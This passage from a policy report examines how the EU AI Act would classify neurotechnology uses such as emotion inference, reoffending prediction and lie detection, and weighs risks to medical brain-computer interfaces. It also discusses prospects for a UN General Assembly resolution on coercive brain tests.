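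The other bans AI that **predicts whether someone will commit a crime** based solely on profiling or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. A prediction from a brain scan alone would probably break this rule. However, researchers mostly propose adding scans to existing risk scores, not replacing them. If a parole board also considers facts such as a prisoner's previous convictions, a government could argue that the prediction is not based solely on profiling. The ban may therefore not cover the most realistic form of neuroprediction.

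Neither ban covers lie detection. The Act treats police polygraphs and similar AI tools as high-risk, so their makers must manage risks, document how the system works and meet standards of accuracy and human oversight. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing. The proposal left the two bans in place.

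| Use of AI with brain recordings | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Inferring a worker's or pupil's emotions | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring a prisoner's emotions in a cell | High-risk |
| Detecting a lorry driver's fatigue | Not emotion recognition, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state |
| Predicting reoffending from a scan alone | Banned |
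| Predicting reoffending from a scan and a criminal record | Probably high-risk |
| Detecting lies in a police interview | High-risk |

Guterres's proposed ban on coercion would protect people in custody better than the AI Act does, because it would apply wherever the person is and whatever else the software considers. As Inside BCI describes it, the ban also has no exception for national security, whereas the AI Act doesn't apply to systems that governments use exclusively for that purpose. The Advisory Committee had warned that such exceptions might leave people with too little protection against misuse of neurotechnology, particularly in counter-terrorism.

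### Could early rules slow down medical devices?

In 2024 a young man in Portugal answered questions from an audience at a UN conference in Geneva, although locked-in syndrome had left him unable to move any part of his body. Lennon reports that a brain-computer interface turned his brain activity into speech in his own voice. A rule that delayed such devices by even a year would harm people who have no other good way to speak.

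In response to this worry, the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee points out that established rules generally govern medical neurotechnology already, while consumer products remain largely unregulated, so most of the new rules would affect products such as headbands, not implants. The Council wrote in resolution 58/6 that people who could benefit medically should have access to neurotechnology. The Committee goes further and treats access to safe, effective devices as part of the right to health, with priority for people who need them over healthy people who want to improve their memory.

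The Committee is less convincing about the burden of compliance. It wants to counter an "entrenched narrative" among companies that human rights rules impede innovation, but it offers no evidence about how such rules have affected the way devices are developed. It reports that start-ups find human rights assessments harder to carry out than large companies do, but it doesn't suggest how to help them.

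The objection largely doesn't apply to a ban limited to coercion, but it does apply to some of the general principles. Brian Nougrères would require a human rights impact assessment before any neural study or product design begins, which could burden a small university laboratory. She would also apply the precautionary principle, which calls for preventive measures before scientists have proved that something is harmful, even when nobody knows how severe the harm might be. Many new implants carry this uncertainty at the start of a trial, so a cautious regulator could use the principle to block research that patients are eager to join.

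Resolution 58/6 contains the wording most likely to cause trouble for doctors. The Council wrote that everyone must be protected from "medical treatment and research to which they are unable to consent". Read literally, this would prevent doctors from using EEG to check an unconscious patient for seizures, or from including people with advanced dementia in a trial that might help them. Delegates presumably meant to prevent abuse, and the sentence is in the preamble, which gives no instructions. But the Advisory Committee should avoid repeating it in the guidelines.

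### Follow-up in the General Assembly

The Third Committee was due to meet from 1 October to 20 November 2026 and consider about 47 resolutions, according to *UNGA81* (2026), a preview by the human rights organisation ISHR. A new resolution on the administration of justice would normally come in this session, two years after the last. It is unclear whether the committee adopted one, and so whether states have taken up any of Guterres's recommendations.

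Any new resolution that only "takes note of" the report would barely change the status of Guterres's recommendations. A resolution that called on states to prohibit coercive brain tests would still not be binding, but lawyers could cite it as the position of the world's governments and not just of the Secretary-General.

The countries that proposed the 2024 resolution would be the obvious ones to propose such a text. United Nations records list 28 original sponsors, most of them European, along with Brazil, Canada, Mongolia, Paraguay and South Korea. India, whose police use BEOS, wasn't a sponsor, nor were the United States and China.

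The two Council resolutions and the Assembly's 2024 resolution on neurotechnology all passed without a vote. This is limited evidence of agreement, because it means only that no member objected strongly enough to ask for a vote, and the United States had no seat on the Council in April 2025.

Consensus on other subjects was fragile in autumn 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Tries but Fails to Dilute UN Human Rights Resolutions* (2026) describes a concerted US effort to weaken drafts that mentioned women's rights, sexual orientation or the International Criminal Court. The United States also abstained for the first time on the annual North Korea resolution because it mentioned that court, according to IANS's *UN committee adopts North Korean human rights resolution for 22nd year* (2026). In another committee, a draft on AI governance passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United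 States and the European Union objected, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports.

These disputes show how a text can lose support over a passage outside its main subject, though none of them was about neurotechnology. According to Global Issues, Guterres's report also examines the risks of combining neurotechnology with AI. A draft that turned this into a general statement about who should govern AI might meet the same opposition, while a short paragraph on forced brain tests would have a better chance of winning support.

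Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. His report's recommendations don't expire, but the next Secretary-General may have other priorities. The Neurorights Foundation, which pressed Guterres to prioritise the subject, will have to make its case again. A lack of money may be a bigger obstacle, since ISHR reports that chronic underfunding and a cash shortage are already hampering the UN's human rights work.

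The Assembly could most reliably keep the subject on the UN's agenda by requesting another report for 2028, which UN staff would have to write whoever was Secretary-General. The Advisory Committee's guidelines don't depend on the new Secretary-General either, because the Human Rights Council has already ordered them.
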